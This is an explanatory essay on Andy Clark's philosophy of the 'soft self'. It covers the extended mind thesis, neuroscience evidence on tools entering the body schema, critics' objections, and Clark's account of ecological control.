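# Andy Clark on the Soft Self: Tools, Plasticity and Self-Control

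## What is the soft self, and where did Clark's idea come from?

The soft self is the philosopher Andy Clark's theory of what a person is. Clark thinks a person is a changing coalition of brain, body and technology, and that no single part is the "real" person, with the rest as its tools. Most people, by contrast, assume that a person is a living body with a mind inside its head, and that a notebook, a phone or a wheelchair is something the person uses.

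Clark is a British philosopher of mind whose publisher, Penguin Random House, lists him as professor of cognitive philosophy at the University of Sussex. He works on how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. *Extending the Predictive Mind* (Clark, 2022) connects this work to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain chooses actions by predicting what would follow from them. He set out the idea of the soft self in mid-career, in the 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* and two 2007 essays. All three build on an earlier, narrower claim about memory and belief.

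### Otto's notebook

The earlier claim is the extended mind, the thesis that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's thinking. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is its classic statement. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, was then Clark's colleague at Washington University in St. Louis. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), he recalls that Clark handed him a short draft in March 1995 that already contained the main idea, and that they expanded it together. According to a footnote, the published paper lists its authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", and Clark is first.

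Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. According to measurements they take from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, a quarter-turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise work out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that performs the same rotation. Most people would call that thinking. Yet the implant does the same computation as the button and differs only in its location, and whether location matters is the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process outside the head does a job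 that we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, then that process is cognitive. This rule later became known as the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers use the example of Otto to argue that beliefs, too, can extend outside the skull. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to the museum. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given time. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for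 him as the stored memory does for her. They then imagine a twin whose brain and body match Otto's exactly but whose notebook mistakenly lists 51st Street, so he walks there instead. They argue that the twin's belief differs from Otto's only because of what is written in his notebook.

Otto's notebook qualifies because it is reliably there and he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, and he trusts what he finds more or less automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires this, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark uses these conditions to rule out a book on a shelf at home. He also rules out Google on a mobile phone, because people do not trust search results the way they trust their own memory. Other people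 could count only in rare cases.

The most common objection is that before Otto looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he acquires a second belief, about the street, when he reads the page. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that one could equally say Inga believes her memory holds the address, consults it, and learns the street. Nobody describes her that way, because she ordinarily uses her memory without having any beliefs about it. Otto, by long habit, uses his notebook in the same way.

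Chalmers has come to see some merit in the objection. In the foreword to Clark's 2008 book, he concedes that Otto sees the notebook and reaches for it, and that perception and action are natural boundaries for a mind. Otto's belief about the museum explains why he walked north, but he reached for the notebook because he did not know the address. Chalmers concludes that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind for some explanatory purposes and not for others, and he suggests that our view of Otto himself may change in the same way. He still thinks that the notebook entry and an ordinary belief belong together in any deep account of why people act as they do. But his concession is a problem for the theory of the self, because if the boundary of the mind depends on the question asked, there may be no single answer to where Otto ends.

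The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise a different objection. Biological memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they see little chance of finding laws that also cover notebooks, tattoos and photo albums. Clark answers that he never claimed the mechanisms were alike. His claim is about the role stored information plays in guiding what Otto says and does, and he suspects that the mechanisms inside the head differ from one another too.

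### From an extended mind to a soft self

On the last page of their paper, Clark and Chalmers ask whether an extended mind implies an extended self, and answer, "It seems so." They argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who that person is, and that some of Otto's are in his notebook, so part of who Otto is lies in the notebook. Leaving standing beliefs out of the self would avoid this conclusion, but it would reduce the self to whatever is passing through consciousness at the moment, with almost no continuity from one hour to the next. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

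That argument makes the self larger, but one could accept it and still picture Otto as a biological core with a notebook attached. Clark next gave up the core. He published an early version of his case online in December 2000 as *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, which KurzweilAI republished as *Natural Born Cyborgs* (2001). He wrote that he wanted "to better appreciate what we already are", not to guess at what people might become. In science fiction, a cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine. Clark remarks that he has no implants and does not even wear glasses, yet he counts himself and his readers as "human-technology symbionts". He writes that both minds and selves spread beyond biology.

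Clark develops the theme at length in his 2003 book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs*. In a passage that First Things quotes in a piece on the book, he argues that the old mind-body problem leaves something out. He would replace it with the "mind-body-scaffolding problem", where scaffolding is the culture and technology that people build and that shape them in turn. He thinks human minds are special because they are "tailor-made for multiple mergers and coalitions". If he is right, Otto is an ordinary case, and his notebook stands out only because most people's props are too familiar to notice.

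In *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (2007), Clark defines the soft self as "a constantly negotiable collection of resources", some biological and some artificial. "Negotiable" means that a person can take up new resources, lose old ones, and come to rely on a different mix. In *Messy Minds*, a set of lecture slides, Clark says that neural circuits provide some capacities, while bodily routines and tools provide others, and that none of them is "the seat of the self".

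Clark's reason for denying that the self has a seat comes from an exchange with the philosopher Keith Butler, who had argued that the brain always has the final say in what a person does, so notebooks and the like stay outside the real system. Clark applies the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes have the final say, then the rest of the brain, with all its stored memories, is not part of the person, which hardly anyone would accept. If no part of the brain always has the final say, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested, then by this test there is no person at all. Clark's argument works well against final say as the mark of the self, but it does not rule out every other way of picking out a core. Someone might still propose consciousness or the living body.

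Soft assembly keeps a soft self going by temporarily joining whatever parts are available to do a task, without a fixed plan. One example in *Messy Minds* is the bluefin tuna, whose muscles seem about seven times too weak for its speed and sharp turns. The fish finds swirls in the water, makes more with its tail, and pushes off against them. For a moment, the swimming machine consists of the tuna and the swirls. Clark thinks writing works similarly. A writer rereads old notes, scribbles a few fragmentary ideas in the margin, reorganises everything on a clean sheet, reacts to what is now on the page, and repeats the process. Clark calls it the "Naked Brain Fallacy" to credit the finished argument to the brain alone.

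This picture is somewhat at odds with the case of Otto. His notebook counts as part of his mind because it is always available, whereas a writer's margin notes may matter for only ten minutes. The two cases are compatible if we distinguish episodes of thinking from standing beliefs. A sketch can be part of someone's thinking while the work lasts, and Clark's later wording of the parity principle allows for this, since the outside part counts as cognitive "for that time". Only something as dependable as the notebook can hold what a person believes from week to week. It is less clear whether using a tool for ten minutes adds anything to the *self*, as opposed to the thinking, and the definition of the soft self does not settle this.

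### The two essays of 2007

*Re-Inventing Ourselves* appeared in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, a bioethics journal, in June 2007. It is about human enhancement, and in particular the interface, the point where a person and a machine meet. Clark starts with the example of someone poking about with a stick, who seems to feel the ground at its tip and not the wood in the hand. The interface could be between the hand and the stick, or between the person-with-stick and the world. Clark asks when the second description is right, that is, when a tool changes the person instead of giving the same person something new to use. His answer depends on incorporation, in which the brain retunes itself around the tool. He reused much of the essay in *Supersizing the Mind* the following year.

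The companion essay, "Soft Selves and Ecological Control", is a chapter in *Distributed Cognition and the Will*, an MIT Press volume edited by the philosopher Don Ross and three colleagues. By then, psychology experiments seemed to show that conscious decisions do much less to produce behaviour than people suppose. In a review for the journal *Mind*, Tillmann Vierkant (2009) describes the volume's aim as a new account of the will that incorporates Clark's picture of minds without sharp borders. Clark's chapter responds to the worry that such a mind would be out of control, since its thinking depends on parts scattered through brain, body and surroundings, with none in charge. He argues that good control often means setting goals and leaving much of the detail to reliable parts, an arrangement he calls ecological control.

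Reviewers found the chapter promising but unfinished. Vierkant calls its model "a very rough sketch". Olav Gjelsvik, in a review of *Distributed Cognition and the Will*, admires the care with which Clark argues that people have no central cognitive essence, but he singles out Clark's remark about punishment: "We imprison the body and brain, not the laptop!" Clark treats this as a matter of social and legal convenience. Gjelsvik suspects that it is more than that, and that an accountable person needs a moral centre, a stock of basic moral insights from which to govern their own conduct. A soft self could perhaps have such a centre, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

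### Sterling's fear and the locked-in agent

Clark opens *Re-Inventing Ourselves* with a view he opposes, taken from a short article on the "human-machine frontier" that the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling published in *Wired* in May 2004. Japan had a fast-growing elderly population and too few carers, and its engineers were imagining walking wheelchairs and mobile arms that would fetch things. Sterling saw "ethical hell at the interfaces". The gadgets might be brilliant, he wrote in a passage Clark quotes, but their "CPU" would be a person, someone old and frail, "pitifully limited, possibly senile". Sterling was comparing the user to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out its instructions. In his picture, a frail person is nominally in charge of powerful equipment but unable to manage it.

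Clark thinks the image rests on a mistake about people in general. It presents the human being as a "locked-in agent", with a fixed mind that consists only of a biological brain, inside a body with fixed limits. Technology can support such an agent from outside but cannot change what it is. Clark replies that human brains adjust to new limbs, senses and sources of information so thoroughly that the new equipment can become part of the person, a capacity he calls profound embodiment. On this view, when the wheelchair and the arm work well, they are part of the agent, and there is no separate operator inside who could be feeble.

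Sterling's user, who is old and possibly senile, closely resembles Otto, and Clark describes real people in a similar position in *Messy Minds*. Carolyn Baum, head of occupational therapy at Washington University's medical school, studied people with Alzheimer's disease in inner-city St. Louis. They scored so low on a standard set of tests that they should not have been able to live alone, but they did. They filled their homes with memory books, pictures and door labels, kept important things in open view, and had practised routines for using it all. Clark asks his audience to imagine a world in which every human brain had this profile and society had grown up around such props. People there would not see the labels as a sign of deficiency, just as people here don't pity a mathematician for needing paper.

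The example is evidence against Sterling's assumption that a person with a weak brain is helpless. It is weaker evidence that the labels were part of the people who lived among them, because a defender of the locked-in view can describe the same homes as excellent tools for damaged minds. It also doesn't fully answer Sterling's worry. Alzheimer's disease gets worse, and someone who can no longer keep up the routines will lose the benefit of the props, whether or not the props count as part of that person.

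Clark calls mergers of person and machine "neutral" in themselves, admits that they raise the prospect of coercion and subjugation, and describes his own attitude as cautious optimism. A reviewer of his earlier book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* in Metapsychology had taken him to be arguing that people who are already cyborgs have nothing to fear from new technology. The reviewer objected that this does not follow, because each technology still needs judging on its own merits, for individuals and for larger groups. Clark argues much the same in the 2007 essay, saying that if tools help to make people what they are, people have all the more reason to choose them carefully.

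## When does a tool become part of a person?

Clark needs to know what an interface is before he can say whether a person with a stick ends at the hand or at the stick's tip. *Re-Inventing Ourselves* starts from the philosopher John Haugeland's definition of an interface as a point where parts of a system interact in ways that are reliable, well defined and relatively simple. Haugeland thought the contact between human senses and the world is far too rich to count as simple, so he concluded that no interface separates people from their surroundings and that mind, body and world are intermingled.

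Clark agrees with much of this. According to research that he cites, baseball fielders catch a high ball by running so that its path keeps looking straight against the background, rather than by calculating where it will land. Their eyes serve as an open channel that guides their legs from moment to moment. But Clark doesn't think a rich connection rules out an interface. Computers on a very fast network exchange enormous amounts of data and can work as one machine, yet people still count them as separate because anyone can unplug one and connect another. For Clark, an interface is a well-defined point where someone could detach one part and attach a different one, no matter how much information passes through it.

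On this definition, the grip on the stick is a real interface, since the person can drop the stick and pick up another. But the network shows that a single working whole can have interfaces inside it. The most common reason for calling a stick a mere tool is probably that it is easy to put down, but that doesn't settle whether it is part of the agent while in use.

### Incorporation and use

Clark distinguishes incorporating a tool from merely using it, in reply to an imagined critic who says everyone already knows that people can learn to use tools fluently. The distinction depends on the body schema, a set of non-conscious neural settings that define the body by what it can do, such as how far it can reach. This differs from the body image, which is a person's conscious idea of their own body. In incorporation, practice with a tool resets the schema, so the brain automatically treats anything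 within the tool's range as within reach. In mere use, the brain represents the tool and its properties, such as its length, and works out from them what the person can now reach. Clark thinks people typically start with mere use and progress to incorporation.

Clark then imagines beings who never make tools part of themselves, but who calculate how to use them so quickly and well that an onlooker couldn't tell them from human experts. He says the two strategies would still be distinct, and that only the humans would have formed new wholes with their tools. Asking the beings whether they were calculating wouldn't help, because he allows that the inference might be unconscious. His test therefore depends on what happens inside the brain, and skilled performance alone can't show that anyone has passed it.

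Practice can also change what using a tool feels like. The performance artist Stelarc has a mechanical third hand, which he controls with muscles in his legs and abdomen. After years of practice, he reports that he simply wills the hand to move, without first willing his legs to do anything. The hand has become transparent equipment, meaning that he acts through it without attending to it. Clark suspects that changes in the body schema produce this feeling, but he presents the link as speculation.

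### Rakes and sticks

The best evidence that brains retune themselves around tools comes from Japanese macaques. For *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Iriki and colleagues trained monkeys to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from neurons that respond to both touch and vision. Such a neuron might fire when something touches the monkey's hand and also when the monkey sees something near the hand. The area in which a visible object makes the neuron fire is its visual receptive field. After the monkeys used the rake, the visual receptive fields of some neurons expanded to cover its whole length.

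Maravita and Iriki review this experiment and its successors in *Tools for the body (schema)* (2004). Five minutes of raking stretched the receptive fields, but just holding the rake did not. The change appeared in neurons that respond to touch on the arm or hand, but not in those that respond to touch on the fingers, which makes sense because a rake extends an arm's reach but cannot pinch. In a later version, the monkeys watched their own hands on a video screen. Receptive fields formed around the image of the hand and, after tool use, stretched along the image of the rake. When the experimenters blanked out everything except a spot at the rake's tip, the fields formed around the spot. The monkeys also pulled back their real hands when a picture of a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen.

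Clark reports the five minutes but not the two weeks of training before them. Macaques rarely use tools in the wild, and all of the more than thirty monkeys trained this way needed at least two weeks to learn to use the rake. During the training, genes linked to neural growth became more active in the part of the brain that holds these neurons. Monkeys' brains do adapt to tools, but this takes more training than Clark's summary suggests.

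For humans, Clark cites a 2000 study by Anna Berti and Francesca Frassinetti of spatial neglect, a condition in which brain damage makes a person ignore one side of space. He writes of "human subjects", but the result comes from a single patient, P.P., who neglected the left side only in the space close to her body. Asked to mark the middle of a nearby line, she marked it too far to the right. She had no trouble doing this for distant lines with a laser pointer. When she reached for the same distant lines with a long stick, the rightward error returned, as if the stick had turned far space into near space.

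A second patient complicates this reading, because that patient made larger errors with a stick than with a laser pointer at both distances. The errors therefore depended on whether the patient was reaching or pointing. The case of a third patient, B.V., fits Clark's view better. He often failed to notice a touch on his left hand if a light flashed at the same moment on his right. Maravita and Iriki report that he missed 77% of touches when the light was near his right hand and 35% when it was farther away. He missed 58% when he held a stick that reached the distant light, and 31% when the stick lay on the table, out of contact with his hand.

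Clark stresses that the monkeys' neurons changed only with active use, but then quotes Berti and Frassinetti as saying that "simply holding a stick" remaps space in humans. He doesn't remark on this mismatch between the species. P.P. and B.V. were reaching or pointing with their sticks, but neither had special training, whereas some other patients showed similar effects only after practice. Maravita and Iriki suggest that pointing with a stick may be so simple that people need no training for it, while raking in an object does require some. When healthy volunteers held two toy golf clubs, a light at the tip of a club interfered with their sense of touch in the hand that held it, even when the clubs were crossed, and this pattern also built up with practice.

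Most of these human results concern perception. Direct evidence about movement came later, when the neuroscientist Lucilla Cardinali gave people a mechanical grabber. Maravita, who was not involved, said in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body* that this was the first human evidence that tool use changes how people move by changing the body schema.

### Robot arms and new senses

Clark's most futuristic example is a robot arm under the control of a monkey's brain. Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues, in *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates* (2003), taught two macaques to move a cursor to a target with a hand-held pole. Electrodes recorded from neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes, and in the first 30 minutes of each session a computer learned to predict the hand's movements from the recordings. The experimenters then used these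 predictions, instead of the pole, to move the cursor. At first the monkeys kept moving their arms, but they soon stopped, and recordings from their arm muscles confirmed that they could do the task without moving their arms. Finally, the experimenters added a robot arm, so that the monkey's neural signals moved the robot and the robot's position moved the cursor.

The robot responded 60 to 90 milliseconds late. The monkeys' performance dropped and then recovered, after "two full days of practice" according to Clark and about seven training sessions according to Carmena and colleagues. More importantly, Clark omits that performance dropped and recovered in the same way when the monkeys drove the robot with the pole. Learning to cope with a sluggish machine is ordinary, so the recovery alone can't show whether the monkeys had incorporated the robot or just become skilled at using it.

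The stronger evidence is that the monkeys' neurons changed how they responded. Carmena and colleagues suggest that the brain had absorbed the dynamics of the equipment into its own representations, and Clark calls it "reasonable to conjecture" that the arm had entered the body schema. But neurons would also change in a brain that had learned an accurate model of the robot and was using it to calculate commands, as Clark's imagined beings do. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025) reports a more recent study of two rhesus monkeys learning to use a brain–computer interface. Their planning activity already reflected the adapted commands before they could have seen the results of their movements. The monkeys were evidently doing more than correcting visible errors, but they could have either absorbed the interface into the body schema or learned to calculate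 commands from a model of it.

The rakes are a better case for Clark, since the neurons' coding of nearby space itself expands. But even with the rakes, Maravita and Iriki listed as an open question in 2004 whether the change depends on the appearance of a longer body or on understanding how far the tool can reach, which is very close to Clark's own distinction. They also expected changes in the body schema to accompany or follow ordinary motor learning.

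Clark's other main example adds a sense rather than a limb. Starting in the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues fitted blind people with a head-mounted camera and a grid of blunt pins that pressed patterns from the camera onto the skin of their backs. In Clark's account, users at first felt only tingling. After wearing the grid during everyday activities such as walking and eating, they began to report rough, quasi-visual experiences of looming objects, and they ducked when someone threw a ball at their heads. Trained users could bat a ball as it rolled off a table with over 95% accuracy. They could switch to a hand-held camera or move the grid to another part of the body without losing the skill, and scratching an itch under the grid did not make them "see" anything.

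Users' control of the camera seems to have been crucial, because it let them discover how the pattern changed when they moved. Clark finds the same condition in all his cases. The equipment must form a loop in which the person's commands change what the person senses, and the person must use it to pursue some goal. Among the machines that Bruce Sterling feared, a walking wheelchair that its user steers could meet this condition, but an arm that fetches things on its own while the user waits probably would not, however useful it was.

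### What happens when the body loses a part

Even if the brain readily redraws its map of the body, an amputation may change that map less than neuroscientists believed for decades. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, a 2020 review, describes monkeys in which the brain's hand area, once cut off from the arm, began to respond to touch on the lower face. But the review cautions that "reorganisation" may be the wrong word, because much of the change came from unmasking existing connections.

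Better evidence came from scanning the same people before and after they lost an arm. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), including Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist who has long questioned the older picture, followed three adults, one of them for five years after the operation. The participants moved their fingers in the scanner before surgery and tried to move their phantom fingers afterwards. The map of the hand barely changed, and the area for the lips did not spread into it. A program trained on the pre-surgery scans could identify which phantom finger a participant was trying to move, with accuracies at the final scans of about 90%, 67% and 89%, all well above chance. The researchers did see some small declines in how distinct the fingers were. Three people is a small sample, but 26 others who had lost an arm an average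 of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps.

These results don't contradict the macaque studies, because they concern the primary sensory and motor areas and the rake neurons lie elsewhere. They do count against the idea that the whole body map is constantly changing. They also suggest that an artificial limb might succeed partly because the map of the old hand has remained stable. Schone and colleagues point out that brain–computer interfaces could use this detailed, lasting map for years. Learning still plays a large part, as *Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure* (2017) illustrates. Monkeys with long-standing amputations learned to make a robot reach and grasp using neural signals, and in one experiment the median time for a successful trial fell from about 370 seconds to 60.

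The phantom hand raises a more basic difficulty for Clark. If the brain's map determined what belongs to a person's body, these three people would each still have the hand that a surgeon removed. The map can be wrong, and a brain that treats a rake as an arm might be wrong in the same way. Clark can reply that he defines incorporation as retuning that reflects new opportunities to act and sense. The rake lets the monkey reach farther, but a phantom hand can't pick anything up. On this definition, incorporation depends on what the person and the equipment can do together as well as on retuning.

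### From the body to the mind

So far Clark has argued only that bodies can grow to include tools. He admits that whether minds can grow in the same way is "murkier by far", because no one knows what in the brain would correspond to a stretched receptive field.

Clark argues that a device can be part of a person's mind even if they don't understand how it works, since they don't understand how most of their own brain works either, and that is surely part of their mind. This shows that mental extension is possible, but he still needs a way to tell when it happens. He proposes that a person incorporates an outside source of information when they develop a problem-solving routine in which they take its availability for granted. Looking there at the right moment is part of the routine, and the brain doesn't first note that the information is there and then decide to fetch it. Similarly, the macaque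 reaches without first considering the length of the rake.

His example is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues (1997). People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen by moving blocks one at a time into a work area, while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again before putting it down, although one look should have been enough to learn both its colour and its position. They probably took in only one of these facts with each look, just when they needed it, and so used the screen in place of memory. Clark links this to change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes to a scene. He suggests that they feel they see all the detail because they can usually get any of it by looking. But he cautions that in later work people remembered more of the scene than they seemed to.

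The block-copying task is good evidence that people rely on the world in place of memory, but it is less clear why that should make the screen part of anyone's mind. A reviewer of Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why we shouldn't just say that minds are skilled at using their surroundings. The reviewer points out that using a hammer does not make the hammer part of the arm, and raises the same doubt about the monkey, since its revised body map is still inside its head.

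### Three grades of embodiment

Clark ends his argument with a claim about what kind of creature humans are. He distinguishes three ways of having a body and illustrates the first two with robots. Shakey, an early mobile robot from the Stanford Research Institute, comes close to "mere embodiment", in which reasoning produces the solution and the body only carries it out, with a central controller managing every small movement.

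Barbara Webb's robot cricket has "modest embodiment". It finds a mate by following the mate's song, partly because of where its sensors sit and how long signals take to travel inside it. The body does some of the processing that a program would otherwise have to do. But this method is built in, and the robot can't learn a new one if its body changes or breaks.

A creature with profound embodiment can keep learning such tricks, using whatever its body and surroundings offer. Clark says that profound embodiment comes in many degrees and places primates, especially humans, near this end of the scale. This claim is easier to defend than any claim about a particular tool. Someone could deny that a rake is ever part of a monkey and still accept that monkeys and people are built to keep finding new ways of acting through new equipment. Accepting this would be enough to undermine Sterling's picture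 of a fixed mind in a fixed body, but a soft self also requires that some of the equipment be part of the person.

### Rupert's objection

The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks that step is a mistake. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he contrasts extended cognition with what he calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking takes place within the organism but depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on outside props. Both views can explain Ballard's results, but the embedded view requires less change in how we think about minds. Rupert argues that we should therefore prefer it unless the extended view explains something more.

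He also warns that needing to know about one thing to understand another doesn't make the first part of the second. No one can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Rupert then argues that the extended view does worse as science, using memory as his test. Suppose people learn a list of married couples, in which John is married to Sally, and then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried, so that John is now with Mary. They learn the second list more slowly than they would a fresh one, because the old pairs get in the way. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook has no such trouble. Notebooks also lack some of the strengths of human memory. People remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking them than if they read someone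 else's. With the notebook open in front of them, it should make no difference who wrote the sentence. Psychologists study these patterns, and Rupert concludes that a theory which classes both notebooks and brains as "memory" will explain little about them.

Clark gives Rupert the same answer he gave Adams and Aizawa, that the broad role of stored information in guiding action matters and the detailed mechanism does not. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this only partly convincing, asking how broad the similarity can be before the word "belief" loses its meaning. The reviewer also notes that when a person learns something new, many of their other beliefs adjust automatically, but the entries in a notebook don't.

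In a later exchange, Rupert argued that cognitive science should study lasting, integrated systems, which in practice means organisms. Clark responded with an imaginary creature called Metamorpho, which grows legs, wings and eyes from wood, metal or whatever else is available, and sheds them when it no longer needs them. A scientist would study its permanent trunk to treat a disease that stops it growing new parts, but would study the whole animal as it currently is to understand how it moves. Clark thinks human minds deserve both kinds of study. The comparison makes temporary parts easier to accept, but Clark acknowledges that we can't see where a mind stops in the way we can see that Metamorpho's wings belong to it.

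He has since conceded that science alone is unlikely to settle whether cognition extends beyond the organism. For the body, Clark has a test and some good evidence that tools can pass it, at least for a while. In the patients who needed practice, the effect faded after a rest. For the mind, Clark and Rupert each have a plausible way of describing the facts. Rupert also noticed that Clark had not always been willing to extend the self along with the mind. In a 1998 paper, Clark held back, partly because he was concerned about agency and moral responsibility.

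## Who is in control if the self is spread across brain, body and tools?

The worry that nobody is in charge of a mind spread across brain, body and tools had once held Clark back, but by 2007 he thought he could answer it. In "Soft Selves and Ecological Control", he argues that the worry rests on the wrong idea of control. On his account, brains use whatever help is available from moment to moment, combining it into a temporary system for solving the problem at hand. Their control is ecological, meaning that they set the goals but don't manage every detail of what that system does. Clark starts with simple systems and then argues that human reasoning works the same way.

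### Robots that let their legs swing

Clark describes the simple systems at length in *The Active Body*, the first chapter of *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walks by precisely controlling the angles of its joints, which uses a lot of energy. Asimo needs about 3.2 units of energy to carry one unit of weight one unit of distance, while a human needs about 0.2.

Humans do so much better partly because a leg swings forward largely by itself, like a pendulum. Some machines can walk with no motor or computer. On a gentle slope, gravity and a few mechanical linkages, such as a knee, are enough to give them a realistic gait. Toymakers built simple versions in the 19th century.

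A powered robot can use the same effect, with a controller that only pushes or damps the swing at the right moments. One such robot matches the human score of about 0.2. Another, Toddler, learns to use the way its legs swing. It can change speed, walk backwards, and adapt to bricks, carpet or a moving treadmill. An apparent defect can also help. The running robot Puppy had aluminium feet that slipped slightly, and it began to fall over when its builders added rubber pads to stop the slipping.

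Toddler is a good example for Clark because its controller leaves most of the movement to the legs and can still change the robot's speed and direction. But engineers gave these robots their goals, and a swinging leg has no goals of its own that could conflict with them. The robots therefore show how a controller can achieve a goal by relying on other parts, but not what makes a goal a person's own.

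To extend the lesson to thought, Clark returns to the block-copying experiment, in which people's eye movements showed that they kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising it. When asked how they would do the task, many people describe a different method, in which they look once, note a block's colour and position, and then move it. When the experimenters changed a block's colour while someone was looking away, the person usually didn't notice. When they changed the demands of the task, people shifted the balance between remembering and looking. People intended to copy the pattern, but they didn't consciously choose this way of doing it.

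Clark concludes from such cases that people tend to use whatever mix of resources in the brain, body and surroundings gets an acceptable result with the least effort. He admits that it is hard to say how to compare the effort of recalling a fact with that of moving the eyes. *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, a commentary on the book, treats this principle as central to Clark's argument and raises the question of who controls how the resources are assembled. Clark's answer is the biological brain, which seems to give the self back the core that he had denied it. He could reply that the brain may do the assembling without being the whole person, but its role would still differ from a notebook's.

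### The argument from hidden processes

Clark makes a second argument about control near the end of *Re-Inventing Ourselves*. A patient who steers a wheelchair through a brain–computer interface will not usually know how it works or be able to reprogram it. One might fear that the patient has given up some self-control to the machine. Clark replies that the brain is already full of what he calls "zombie processes", which work unconsciously in everything from grasping an object to having a flash of insight. His argument has five steps:

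1. Many of the processes that produce a person's thoughts and actions are hidden in the brain, where the person cannot inspect them.
2. People nevertheless have enough self-control to be responsible for much of what they do.
3. Therefore, the fact that a process is hidden does not by itself remove self-control or responsibility.
4. A well-tuned device adds more processes that are hidden in a similar way.
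5. Therefore, a person who relies on such a device could still be self-controlled and responsible.

Clark concludes only that this "must at least be possible", and only for well-tuned technology. He gives no assurance about any particular device. A device may also be unreliable or serve its maker's interests instead of its user's, and those faults would matter just as much if the user understood exactly how it worked.

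The second step is also conditional, since Clark writes "insofar as" people have self-control despite their hidden processes. Someone who thinks that unconscious processes already undermine responsibility could conclude that machines undermine it further. Most people do hold each other responsible, so the fourth step is easier to attack. The hidden processes that guide a hand towards a cup have developed along with the person and adjust when the person misses or wants something else, while software may do neither. Clark partly allows for this by saying that successful integration requires constant feedback, with sensing and acting under the person's intentional control. But then self-control depends on how a process responds to the person, and we learn little by comparing how well hidden it is with a process in the brain.

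### How small is the self?

The fear of hidden processes is strongest in people who identify the self with conscious thought. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has pointed out that the less a person counts as part of themselves, the more of what moves them seems to come from outside. On the narrowest definition of the self, even their own habits and memories are outside forces, and they control almost nothing. Clark and Chalmers similarly warned against shrinking the self to whatever is passing through consciousness.

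Clark also draws on Dennett's positive view of the self. In a passage from *Natural-Born Cyborgs* quoted in Heersmink's *Varieties of the extended self* (2020), Clark says that Dennett links the self to whatever "we experience as being under our direct control". Clark thinks this leaves room for selves that are partly technological. Heersmink's example is Jim Ewing, who rock climbs with a bionic leg that takes signals from his muscles and lets him feel its position. Ewing said it was more as if the robot were attached to him than as if he were attached to the robot.

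This test suits Ewing's leg better than it suits hidden processes. Nobody experiences the brain's unconscious processes as under direct control, so a strict test would exclude them from the self, along with the software in the leg. Clark needs a looser version, in which a hidden process can belong to a person because it helps them do the things they control.

### Ships and termites

The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks that being in control takes more than having parts that work well together. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) compares a termite colony with a ship that steers by a map. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan, because each one does its own work and responds to the others. On the ship, the crew takes readings and uses them to mark the ship's position on the map. Someone compares the position with the destination and orders a course, the crew carries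 out the order, and the cycle starts again. Most of the sailors don't need to know where the ship is, but the information comes together on the map, and decisions made with the map change where the ship goes.

Ismael argues that people are like the ship. They keep a running account of where they are, what they want and what they have done, and they use it to decide what to do next. She compares this account to a chief executive whose organisation mostly runs itself. Because the account includes the past, a person can also make promises and carry out long plans. Ismael is arguing against Dennett, who she thinks treats the account as chatter that has no effect on behaviour, though she notes that he gives it a much larger role elsewhere.

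Ismael's view is closer to Clark's than it may first appear. A chief executive who sets goals and ignores daily operations is exercising something like ecological control. Ismael does not think there is a little person inside the head reading the map, and she accepts, in a note citing Clark, that the boundary between body and environment is soft. But Clark's definition of a soft self as "a constantly negotiable collection of resources" could describe the termites as easily as the ship. If Ismael is right, a soft self is in control only when some of those resources keep track of the whole and guide it, which Clark's definition doesn't require.

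A map can be wrong. *Recomposing the Will* (Hall, Johansson and de Léon, 2013) describes a survey in which people rated how far they agreed with moral and political statements. The experimenter then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements with a glued strip of paper and asked people to explain their answers. People noticed only half of the reversals on current issues, and fewer on abstract principles. In 65% of the trials where they missed the reversal, they argued for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

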